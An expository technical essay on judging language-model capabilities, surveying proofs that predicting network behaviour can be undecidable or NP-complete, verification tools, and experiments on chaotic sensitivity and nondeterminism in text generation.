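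A dispute over letter puzzles shows how one failure can support both readings. Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the new puzzles required counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf accept this sort of excuse only if the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. It is debatable whether counting is separate from analogy in a shuffled alphabet, and more experiments won't settle this until the two sides agree on what the task is.

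In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) would drop the concept of competence. He follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write, and he argues that critics judge models by contestable theories. Nobody asks whether a calculator knows what "1+2" truly means, which is reasonable for a tool whose tasks are fixed. But a forecaster who wants to know how a model will do on new tasks still has to estimate something beyond its past scores.

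### Who has to prove what

If every failure might hide a competence that some untried prompt would reveal, then no failure could ever be evidence that a model cannot do a task. The claim that the model "can" do the task is then empty, because it is compatible with every possible result.

The search for a prompt that works must also limit which prompts count, because a prompt that contains a finished proof will get the proof out of any model that can copy. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is present only if average performance across a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. Failures are much stronger evidence against a capability under this definition, since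 a sample of prompts is a good guide to an average. But a low average doesn't rule out a single strange prompt that works, and a determined misuser will look for that prompt.

A prompt can also improve some answers while making others worse. After someone found a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real", Ernest Davis tried a version that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 then sometimes answered meaningful questions with "Yo be real" and many easy ones with "I don't know". Anyone who claims that a prompt reveals an ability should therefore test the prompt on the whole task.

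Claims about what models cannot do can be empty in the same way. Bender and Koller consider what would follow if models trained only on unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as models trained on translations. They say this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they can reply this way, it is unclear what a model could do that would count against their conclusion. Wang and Ma make a similar complaint about Chomsky. They say the thesis that language models can never have true intelligence, however much they learn, is unfalsifiable.

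Both sides therefore have a burden of proof. People who say that a model can't do something should describe the output that would prove them wrong, and people who say that it can should estimate how much failed effort would change their minds.

### How far proofs and failures reach

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether theorems on architectures apply to the systems people use. Dijkstra's preference for proof suggests a way round the limits of testing, and theorems exist about what transformers, the usual design for language models, can compute in a single pass. But a proof only shows that something follows from a specification. The programming essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a program whose proof assumes that no other program is writing to the same file. A theorem about one pass may likewise reveal little about a model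 that writes a long chain of thought and calls other programs. Bender and Koller's argument has the same weakness if developers add images, or rewards for correct answers, to the training. So does the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that errors accumulate over long outputs, if a model can correct its mistakes. Those who believe in principled limits can reply that an addition may move a limit without removing it, but they have to show this for each addition.

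The other part is about how much failed effort should count. Ron Jeffries, a software developer, calls Dijkstra's saying "formally correct, and completely misleading", because no method gives certainty and testing can reduce errors as far as anyone is willing to pay for. Inability claims can likewise be well supported without being proved. *Position* (2025) describes a model from educational testing that quantifies this support. A test-taker with the necessary skills fails an item with probability s (a slip), and one without them passes with probability g (a guess). Each independent failure multiplies the odds against the test-taker having the skills by (1 − g)/s. If s is 20% and g is 5%, one failure multiplies the odds by 4.75, and five failures multiply them by about 2,400.

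Repeated failures are stronger evidence of a limit when they are independent. If the same badly formatted prompt caused five failures, they are worth little more than one. Ten different failed approaches by people who want the model to succeed are better evidence than a thousand failed runs of one script. Even a thorough search covers only the models tested, so a claim about "all language models, present and future" also needs an argument about how such models are built.

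## What has been proved about the difficulty of predicting networks

Computer scientists have proved that, for some kinds of question, no method can answer every case quickly, or at all. Several of these proofs concern neural networks, and they cover both exact questions and coarse ones, such as whether a network will ever enter a given set of states. If they applied to the models people use, they would seriously challenge Jenner's view that important coarse facts should be possible to predict. Whether they apply depends on what each proof assumes about the network, its arithmetic and the length of the run.

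### Unpredictable even from a known start

The proofs start from the Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. It reads one symbol at a time and, depending on that symbol and its state, writes a new symbol, changes state and moves one place left or right. Such a machine can run any program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes another program's text, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

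In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) used this result to distinguish two kinds of unpredictability. The rule 4x(1 − x) is chaotic but has a shortcut, because each step only doubles the angle θ. If θ is measured in half-turns, doubling it shifts its binary digits one place to the left, so anyone with enough digits of θ can look up the state a million steps ahead. Moore described a similar system as "chaotic, but not complex".

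He then changed the rule slightly, so that a few digits around the point determine which digits replace them and whether the whole sequence shifts left or right. Rules of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, and Moore showed that a single particle bouncing between suitably curved mirrors can follow such a rule. Deciding whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then as hard as deciding whether a machine will stop, "even if the initial conditions are known exactly". In his own example, nearby starting points separate more slowly than exponentially, so the usual sign of chaos is missing. Long-run averages, including the Lyapunov exponent, can also be uncomputable, so statistical prediction, which works for 4x(1 − x), can fail in these systems.

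For language models this matters more than chaos does, because Moore's argument survives a perfect copy of the prompt.

### A tape stored in a number

The argument applies to networks only if a network can imitate a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, showed that fewer than 100,000 simple units are enough if the network's output at one step becomes its input at the next. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992), they reduced the number to about 1,000, using fractions as weights, and the network's running time was proportional to the Turing machine's.

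*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) reduces the network to width 4, meaning no layer has more than four units. Its construction shows how a network can run a program even though its weights never change. The network stores the machine's tape in the numbers it outputs and takes back as input at each step.

Bournez and colleagues encode the tape as a base-4 fraction, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3, a device that they trace to Siegelmann and Sontag. The tape 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Ordinary binary would not work because the fractions 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would share a code. Reading the first binary digit would also require a function that jumps at one half, and these networks compute only continuous functions.

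A tape that starts with 0 always has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and a tape that starts with 1 has a code between 3/4 and 1. The gap in the middle gives a continuous function room to rise. The network reads the first digit of x with the formula

1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4),

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. For x = 7/16 both ReLU terms are 0 and the formula gives 1, so the first symbol on the tape is 0. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the digit removes it. Here 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which is the code for the rest of the tape, a single 1. To put a symbol on the front of a tape, the network divides the code by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4.

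One of the network's four numbers contains the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another contains the machine's internal state followed by the tape to the right. A third is scratch space. To move the head one place to the right, the network takes a digit off the front of the right-hand tape and puts it on the front of the left-hand one. Each step of the machine takes a fixed number of passes through the network. If the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program written on its tape, then a single network with fixed weights can run every program, depending only on its starting numbers.

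The remaining number is a flag, which is the new part of the construction. Nearly every number between 0 and 1 has a 0 or a 2 somewhere in its base-4 digits and so represents no tape. Without the flag, a network started from such a number might reach a target region by accident, which would ruin a proof about whole ranges of starting points. So the network checks the leading digits before each step and raises the flag if one of them is invalid. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit after the point is 0, so the flag jumps to 1/2 and can never come down again.

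### How the number of steps changes the difficulty

Bournez and colleagues used the construction to measure the difficulty of reachability, the question of whether any starting point in a given box can lead the network into a given target region. An engineer might ask this about a network that steers a vehicle, with a collision as the target. This is a coarse prediction because the answer is only a yes or no about the kind of outcome. The difficulty of the question depends on the limit on the number of steps.

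When the limit is written in tally marks, it can't exceed the length of the question, and reachability is NP-complete. A yes answer can then be proved briefly by giving a starting point from which anyone can run the network and see it arrive. But nobody knows a method for finding such a point that is fast in every case, meaning that its running time grows at most as a power of the question's length. A fast method would also make it possible to quickly solve every other problem whose yes answers are quick to check, and most experts doubt that such a method exists.

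If the limit is written in binary instead, thirty digits can express a billion steps, so the run can be exponentially longer than the written question. Reachability is then NEXP-complete. Even checking a proposed starting point can take exponential time, and it has been proved that no method is fast in every case.

With no limit, the question is undecidable. If the answer is yes, running the network will eventually confirm it, but no general method can confirm every case where the answer is no. This is true even when the box is a single known point, the case Moore described.

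The problem is NP-complete at width 4 even when restricted to one pass through the network. With two more units of width, this result extends to the smooth functions that many modern networks use in place of ReLU, even if the verifier may tolerate small errors. The proofs do not cover attention, which Bournez and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Transformers that check a long text

Other researchers have proved results about attention, using simplified transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a text once and gives an answer without generating text, accepts at least one text of any length. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether any message containing certain warning signs can get past a spam filter. They proved that the question is undecidable, even when the number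 of bits in the encoder's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

A network without a loop can be this hard to analyse because the text it reads can contain a record of another machine's loop. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) gives a simple version of this argument for state space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running summary through the text. The proof starts from a machine that can only add one to either of two counters, subtract one or test for zero, which is enough to do anything a Turing machine can. The network reads a supposed log of the machine's run, keeps a total for each counter and accepts the log only if every entry is legal and the machine stops at the end. An acceptable text therefore exists exactly if the machine stops. The proof for transformers uses tiling patterns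 instead of logs.

Real attention spreads its weight over all positions in a text, giving more to those with higher scores. Sälzer and colleagues assume "hardmax" attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the top score, and they let the encoder use exact information about each position's number. When they restrict the encoder, the question becomes decidable but usually stays hard, and the same is true of state space models whose running summary keeps its components separate:

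| Restriction | Transformer encoder | State space model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of text length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Maximum text length, in tally marks | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximum text length, in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, at most NEXP |
| Fixed number of bits | Decidable but NEXP-hard | PSPACE-complete |

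(PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The entry for fixed bits in transformers allows any way of encoding positions.)

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, use a still simpler kind of attention, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. The memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer, and on standard assumptions the time can grow doubly exponentially.

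The reason is that a small transformer of this kind can check a count that runs up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with the transformer's size. For N = 6 this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The shortest text that the transformer accepts can therefore be extremely long, and a tester who tried every shorter text would find none that it accepts.

These results also hold for arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, which makes them more realistic than proofs that need exact fractions. Bergsträßer and colleagues add the condition that the machine must always sum numbers in the same order, which matters in practice. But an acceptable text of 10¹⁹ tokens is irrelevant to a model that can take in at most a million. The most relevant row of the table for such a model is the one where the maximum text length is written in tally marks, and there the problem is NP-complete.

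### What the theorems leave open

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that undecidability results restrict what people can achieve, and that these restrictions "are inviolable". They are inviolable only when the theorems' assumptions hold, and each assumption limits what the theorems establish about a particular trained model.

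An undecidability theorem rules out any method that is right about every network in a class, but it doesn't make any single network unpredictable. Moore gives the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would ever stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, showed that the machine never will, even though the general halting problem is undecidable.

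The constructions also need exact numbers. Each time the network by Bournez and colleagues removes a symbol from a tape, it multiplies any error in the code by 4, so 20 removals in a row increase an error about a trillionfold. An ordinary 64-bit number holds roughly 26 base-4 digits, so on a real computer the tape, which is unlimited in theory, would hold only about 26 symbols. Adding more numbers to the network would lengthen the tape, but any fixed network would still have a finite one.

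Random noise can remove undecidability. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) studies systems whose long-run statistics no algorithm can compute, and proves that adding even a little noise makes those statistics efficiently computable, although it also makes the next few steps harder to predict. The noise stops the system from simulating a Turing machine, presumably because it corrupts the stored digits. The theorem is not about language models, and drawing tokens at random is a different kind of noise, because a model that writes out its working in text can read back each symbol perfectly, however randomly it was chosen.

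People sometimes appeal to Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can ever establish that an AI system is safe. *More Really is Different* (2008) gives a simple form of the theorem, which says that any non-trivial question about the relation between a Turing machine's inputs and outputs is undecidable. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some machines and no for others. To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints the sentence. The new program prints the sentence only if P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do.

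So no safety checker can give the right answer for every program, but engineers don't need one that does. They can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and release only systems that pass, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. They can also limit the question to a fixed number of steps. Whether a program prints the sentence within a million steps on a known input is decidable, because someone can run it and look. The argument from Rice's theorem is stronger for an AI system that writes new programs and runs them without a time limit, because a checker for the whole system would have to handle almost any program.

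### When everything is finite

A real model has finite memory, which makes otherwise undecidable questions decidable. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and sees only a sliding window of the latest 1,000 tokens. The window can hold 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different texts. Under greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, the text in the window determines the next token, and therefore the next window. Within 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps some window must repeat, and from then on the model repeats the same cycle forever.

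It is therefore decidable whether the model will ever produce a given word from a given prompt. One method is to run two copies from that prompt, one twice as fast as the other, until both have the same window, and then to follow one full cycle. If the word hasn't appeared by the end of that cycle, the model will never produce it.

In practice the guarantee is useless. A computer that had produced a trillion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10³⁰. If each window led to another as if at random, the first repeat would come after roughly 10²⁵⁰⁰ steps, which is also far too many to run. Recurrent networks have the same problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that a recurrent network whose memory is D numbers of k bits each is a finite machine with 2ᵏᴰ states. For 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, this is about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸.

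A similar guarantee holds for random sampling. If every token has a nonzero probability at every step, any window can follow any other within 1,000 steps. The standard theory of Markov chains then implies that the long-run frequency of each token settles to a fixed value that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the argument doesn't rule out this taking longer than the age of the universe.

Trained networks are finite machines, but so are laptops, and a laptop's programs are not easy to predict. The bounded versions of the theorems are a better guide to the difficulty than either the undecidable versions or finiteness alone. Running a copy of a model shows what it does with one known prompt over a few thousand tokens, so the difficulty comes from asking about all prompts at once.

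Most inability claims are claims that no input will produce a given behaviour. For example, the claim that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens will get a model to do something amounts to answering "no" to an NP-complete question. A single successful prompt would prove that the answer is "yes". But unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, some true "no" answers about some networks have no proof of manageable length in any system whose proofs are quick to check. This is a more precise version of the old complaint that a failed test proves little, although it again concerns the worst cases.

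### What verifiers can do

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such claims for a given network. For an image classifier, the claim might be that no image gets a different label from a certain photograph if it differs from it only slightly at each pixel. A ReLU unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If the range of images is narrow, many units do the same one of these for every image in it, so they behave like simple linear functions. The difficulty comes from the unstable units, which could do either. A complete verifier, one that always reaches the right answer given enough time, may have to consider two cases for each unstable unit, so 30 of them can mean about a billion cases. Bournez and colleagues note that the number of unstable units determines how long complete verifiers take in practice.

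Even so, in 2017 Reluplex, an early complete verifier, proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 units. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can prove properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, though typically only for small changes to particular images.

Language models are much harder to verify. They have billions of weights, and replacing one word with another changes the network's input by a large amount, so there is no narrow range of inputs to exploit. In their 2024 survey of earlier work, Sälzer and colleagues found only incomplete methods for verifying transformers, which can fail to prove a true claim.

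A claim about a network can also be hard to state precisely. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it would be extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so probably wouldn't need the network. Robustness to small changes is easier to define, which is one reason verifiers concentrate on it. "Never deceives its users" seems closer to the dog example, and a faster verifier wouldn't make it easier to define.

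One way to avoid verifying a large transformer is to verify a small program that behaves like one. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work with C-RASP, a simple language based on counting that captures much of what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets, for example, counts the opening and closing brackets so far, records a violation if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, and accepts the text if there are no violations and the totals match. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all is undecidable in general, but for each test problem, their tool found a program from examples and verified it in at most 300 seconds in total. This shows that an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. The tests used small formal languages like balanced brackets, so they don't show whether the method scales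 to trained language models.

### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

There is some reason to expect that trained networks are easier to predict than the hard ones in these proofs. The hard networks need digits packed into fractions and gaps in exactly the right places, and nothing in ordinary training obviously favours such constructions. Other NP-complete problems have turned out to be manageable in practice, such as the logical puzzles with huge numbers of variables that programs for checking computer chips routinely solve. Bournez and colleagues also suspect that reachability becomes easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, because such networks can't magnify the hidden digits on which the construction relies. Some kinds of network are trained under that constraint, but ordinary language models are not.

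The difficulty can also come from the prompt instead of the weights. A capable language model can follow a program step by step in its chain of thought, and a user can put any program in the prompt. Suppose the user asks the model to answer "yes" if the program's result is 1 and "no" otherwise, and the model does this reliably. Anyone who could always predict the model's answer without carrying out the computation could then also tell whether the program's result is 1 without running it. Better training makes prediction harder, because a more accurate model follows the program more faithfully.

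Some coarse facts about the model can still be easy to predict. Suppose the user asks for instructions for making a poison if the result is 1, and for a poem otherwise. If the model refuses all such requests, its refusal is easy to predict because it doesn't depend on the result. For safety, then, it matters more whether training makes the important behaviours independent of hard computations than whether trained networks are easy to predict in general.

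A theorem could settle whether a particular behaviour of trained networks is hard to predict. A proof that prediction is feasible would have to show that networks trained by a stated procedure on stated data very probably have some property, such as few unstable units, that lets an algorithm answer a stated question in reasonable time. A proof that prediction is hard would have to show that finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour is hard for typical trained networks, not just for specially built ones.

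Researchers could also test whether training avoids the hard cases by running a complete verifier on trained networks of increasing size, asking the same question about each, and comparing the running times with those for constructed networks of the same sizes. If the times for the trained networks grew only as a modest power of their size, over a wide range, this would be good evidence that training avoids the hard cases for that question. Repeated timeouts would be harder to interpret, because a better verifier might succeed.

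## Whether language models are chaotic

The proofs about networks concern the hardest cases, which may never arise in trained models. Chaos is easier to test for, because researchers can disturb a real model slightly and watch whether the disturbance grows. They have found that a model's wording is very sensitive to such disturbances. It is less clear that exponential growth causes this sensitivity, or that the sensitivity often changes a model's answers and actions.

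### From random networks to text

In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed large recurrent networks with random connection strengths, in which units feed their outputs back into one another. A single number, the gain, scales all the connections. Any activity dies away if the gain is below a critical value, but above that value the activity never settles and nearby starting states separate exponentially.

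Later researchers found a similar boundary in deep networks with random weights, where a signal passes through many layers instead of going round a loop. After enough layers, different inputs look alike on the orderly side of the boundary, while nearly identical inputs end up unrelated on the chaotic side. Little usable information survives in either case, so very deep networks of this kind can learn only near the boundary, at the "edge of chaos". *Chaos in reason* reviews this work and adds that differences between inputs grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. But training changes the weights, so these results don't settle how a trained language model behaves.

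To look for chaos in text generation, researchers must first define the state, the time step and the starting point. *Chaos in reason*, by the physicists Gregorio Jaca, János Török and Kristóf Benedek, defines the state as the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for the tokens in its window. Each new token is one time step, and the prompt is the starting point.

Some other studies count each layer as a time step. A Lyapunov exponent fits this setup only loosely, because it is a long-run average and a model has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. The growth of small differences from layer to layer measures how sensitive one pass through the model is, but it is weak evidence about what happens over thousands of tokens.

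### A disturbance that lies hidden

Jaca and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, using greedy decoding. One of their prompts asked for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. The physicists added random disturbances with a total size of about 0.0004 to these embeddings and compared the resulting runs. A much smaller disturbance would have been lost in rounding error, and a much larger one might have changed the first token.

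In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first. Their hidden states differed slightly, but the difference could shrink for a while, giving a negative exponent over that stretch. Then, at some step, the disturbance changed which token had the highest score. From that point the two runs were continuing different texts, and the distance between their hidden states rose sharply and then levelled off.

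Because the separation grows in jumps, an exponential curve fits it poorly. Jaca and colleagues say this prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and they suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead. When they used a separate program to compare the meanings of whole sentences, the separation grew more gradually.

They also report indirect signs of chaos. In the last layer, the hidden states often came close to earlier ones, followed a similar path for a few steps and then diverged, much like the states in Edward Lorenz's simplified weather model, a classic chaotic system. The states also stayed in a region with far fewer effective dimensions than 1,536. These signs are only weak evidence of chaos, because any text that keeps returning to its subject might produce them.

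### What amplifies a disturbance and what damps it

Jaca and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each part of the model could amplify a small disturbance. The factor was above 1 at essentially every layer for both attention and the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately.

A disturbance affects attention in two ways. First, it changes the values that attention averages. Averaging can't magnify a disturbance by itself, but the learned weights applied alongside it can. Second, the disturbance changes how much each position counts in the average. This second effect is nonlinear, and the physicists attribute attention's state-dependent amplification to it.

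Normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, has the opposite effect. If earlier layers have tripled both a state and the disturbance in it, normalization divides both by three before the next block receives them. It also removes the part of the disturbance that only makes the state longer or shorter. The paper's abstract describes residual connections as stabilizing too, but in its detailed analysis they carry the disturbance past each block, including the part that normalization has removed from the block's input.

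When all these parts worked together, a disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, until rounding noise dominated. Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, gave similar results. So a single pass doesn't amplify a disturbance without limit, and the large separation comes only after a token changes.

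Jaca and colleagues then limited how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, the disturbance never spread from the prompt to the new text. With very small windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the large shared context kept the first new tokens the same. Once the runs had generated enough identical text, the window no longer reached the disturbed prompt. With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach, and the texts diverged after a delay.

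This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward. In ordinary chaos a small error keeps growing, but with medium windows the error can disappear completely if no token changes in time.

### Sensitivity inside a single pass

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, treat layers as time steps. If δₘ is a small disturbance at layer m and δₙ is the difference it causes at layer n, their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" is

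λ = ln(|δₙ| / |δₘ|) / (n − m),

where the disturbance δₘ is made as small as possible. They fed the sentence "Cats are animals" to a 40-layer model, changed one number at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, and looked at the next layer. Disturbances mostly shrank in the earlier layers and grew in the later ones. This is almost the reverse of the pattern that Jaca and colleagues found. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so both may be right, but there is no agreed account yet of where a model is most sensitive.

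In a second experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output to zero, and the model's accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions. However, the test alters every layer's output on every pass, whereas chaos concerns the effect of one slight change at the start. They also define an exponent for repeated text generation but report no measurements of it.

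*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) studied much smaller disturbances in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and found that their effects differed across three ranges of size. In 32-bit arithmetic, a disturbance of Llama's input below about 10⁻¹⁰ was typically rounded away, leaving the output identical to the last bit. Slightly larger disturbances made the output jump erratically, by amounts that hardly depended on the direction of the disturbance. Disturbances of about 0.1 changed the output roughly as ordinary calculus would predict. Changing the precision moved the boundaries between these ranges but didn't remove them.

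To see whether the erratic jumps could change a token, they took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tried a fine grid of disturbances no larger than 10⁻⁸. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and the grid was divided into roughly 800 separate patches, each with a single winning token.

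Near-ties like this one are therefore extremely fragile, but this one was constructed. For the ordinary prompts, the top two scores differed by about 0.5 to 1 on average, and the final hidden state drifted by at most about 0.015. Averaging 100 slightly different passes also removed most of the erratic behaviour, which suggests that it comes from rounding and not from the function that the network approximates. Islam and colleagues suspect that rounding errors cause a significant share of failures in systems of several AI agents, but they didn't test any such systems.

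### Why identical prompts get different replies

Chatbot users can't change an embedding by 0.0004, but rounding on the server can have a similar effect. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* attributes variation in rounding to the arbitrary order in which parallel processors do their work, and argues that chaotic dynamics amplify the resulting noise. Engineers at Thinking Machines dispute that this order is the cause. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. They also point out that a typical pass through a language model contains no sum whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

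They found that the number of requests in a batch matters instead. Suppose attention has to combine information from 1,000 earlier positions. When the server is quiet, the chip may split the work into four parts of 250 to keep its processors in use. When the server is busy, the chip may split the work differently. Each way of splitting the work is repeatable, but the rounding differs between them. Users can't see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

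The model that was asked about Feynman 1,000 times had 235 billion weights, and its most common reply appeared only 78 times. To make the replies identical, the engineers fixed the order of addition. In the example, attention would always use parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232. This method is slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

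Fixing the arithmetic matters more for prediction than the variety of replies, because there is no uncertainty for chaos to amplify when the prompt is also known.

### Growing errors or near-ties?

The jumps could have two explanations. A disturbance might grow exponentially inside the model until it is large enough to change a token. Or it might stay small and change a token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. More precise arithmetic would have different effects in the two cases.

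Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, provide a rough test. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. A reasoning model with seven billion weights gave diverging texts on over 90% of 500 mathematics problems when run in BF16, a common 16-bit format, but on only 2.2% when run in 32-bit arithmetic.

BF16 stores 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part and the 32-bit format stores 23, so rounding errors are about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times smaller in the 32-bit format. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), where errors double at each step, smaller rounding errors would delay divergence by only 16 steps. More generally, if errors grow exponentially at a rate of λ per token, the delay would be about 11/λ tokens. If near-ties are the cause, changed tokens should instead become roughly 65,536 times rarer. The model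 was allowed to write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, so the near-absence of divergence in 32-bit arithmetic fits near-ties better than rapid exponential growth, though it doesn't rule out slow growth.

The token probabilities also point to near-ties. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models. These models also write long texts, so their runs have many chances to diverge.

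Mathematically, greedily decoded text is also more accurately called "sensitive" than "chaotic". A Lyapunov exponent describes how a disturbance grows or shrinks when its size is taken to zero before the run length is taken to infinity. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, a small enough disturbance changes no tokens in a run of any finite length, unless two tokens tie exactly for most likely. The text therefore has no positive exponent in the usual sense. A greedy model with a finite context window must also repeat itself eventually, whereas a chaotic path never does.

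### A feedback loop that really is chaotic

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones removed the step that turns scores into a single token. The model's next input is instead the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The reasoning method Soft Thinking uses similar feedback.

A case with two tokens shows when this loop amplifies a disturbance. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by d, the first token's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. A small change in d changes p at the rate p(1 − p)/T. At a temperature of 1, this rate is 0.25 when the tokens are tied but only 0.0066 when d is 5. At a temperature of 0.1, it is 2.5 for a tie and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ when d is 5. As the temperature approaches 0, the loop approaches greedy decoding,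 where small disturbances have no effect except at a tie.

High temperatures also damp disturbances, because of the division by T. Jones accordingly found chaos at intermediate temperatures. In four long series of runs in which he changed only the temperature, chaos appeared only between about 0.6 and 1.9, and at some settings in that range the model instead repeated a short phrase forever. Changing the temperature alone caused chaos in 11 of the 14 models he tested this way. He also added a fixed vector to the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and found chaos at 20.8% of the settings in one region.

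Jones's results weaken the objection that the main model in *Chaos in reason* was small, because they show that large models can also be chaotic when a continuous state is fed back into them. But his loop keeps the prompt fixed and replaces a single input vector at each step, whereas in ordinary text generation the input grows with each token.

He then took 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops of a model with half a billion weights and changed only how the computer grouped them into batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, this changed the text of 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the repeating ones. The chaotic loops separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents implied. Running the loops again with the same grouping reproduced every one bit for bit, including the chaotic ones. In BF16, nearly all the loops, chaotic or repeating, separated within a step or two.

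Chaos theory also helped Jones make predictions. At certain settings, a repeating phrase stops being stable, and the state stays near it for a while before moving away. Jones used the network's derivatives to predict how long the state would stay, and he was right to within one cycle in 42 of 48 cases. So detailed knowledge of a network can help predict how a chaotic loop will behave, at least near these settings.

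### From different words to different answers

The replies about Feynman first differed in naming his birthplace as Queens or New York City, both of which are correct. To find out whether divergence matters, researchers have to compare the answers as well as the wording.

Jones ran 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 prompts and in batches of 8. With greedy decoding and a written chain of thought, a model with seven billion weights gave different answers to six problems (2.3%). Three reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights, using random sampling with the same random draws in both runs, gave different answers to between 10% and 22% of the problems. All 132 of these changes occurred where at least one run hit a length limit. No answer changed in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits.

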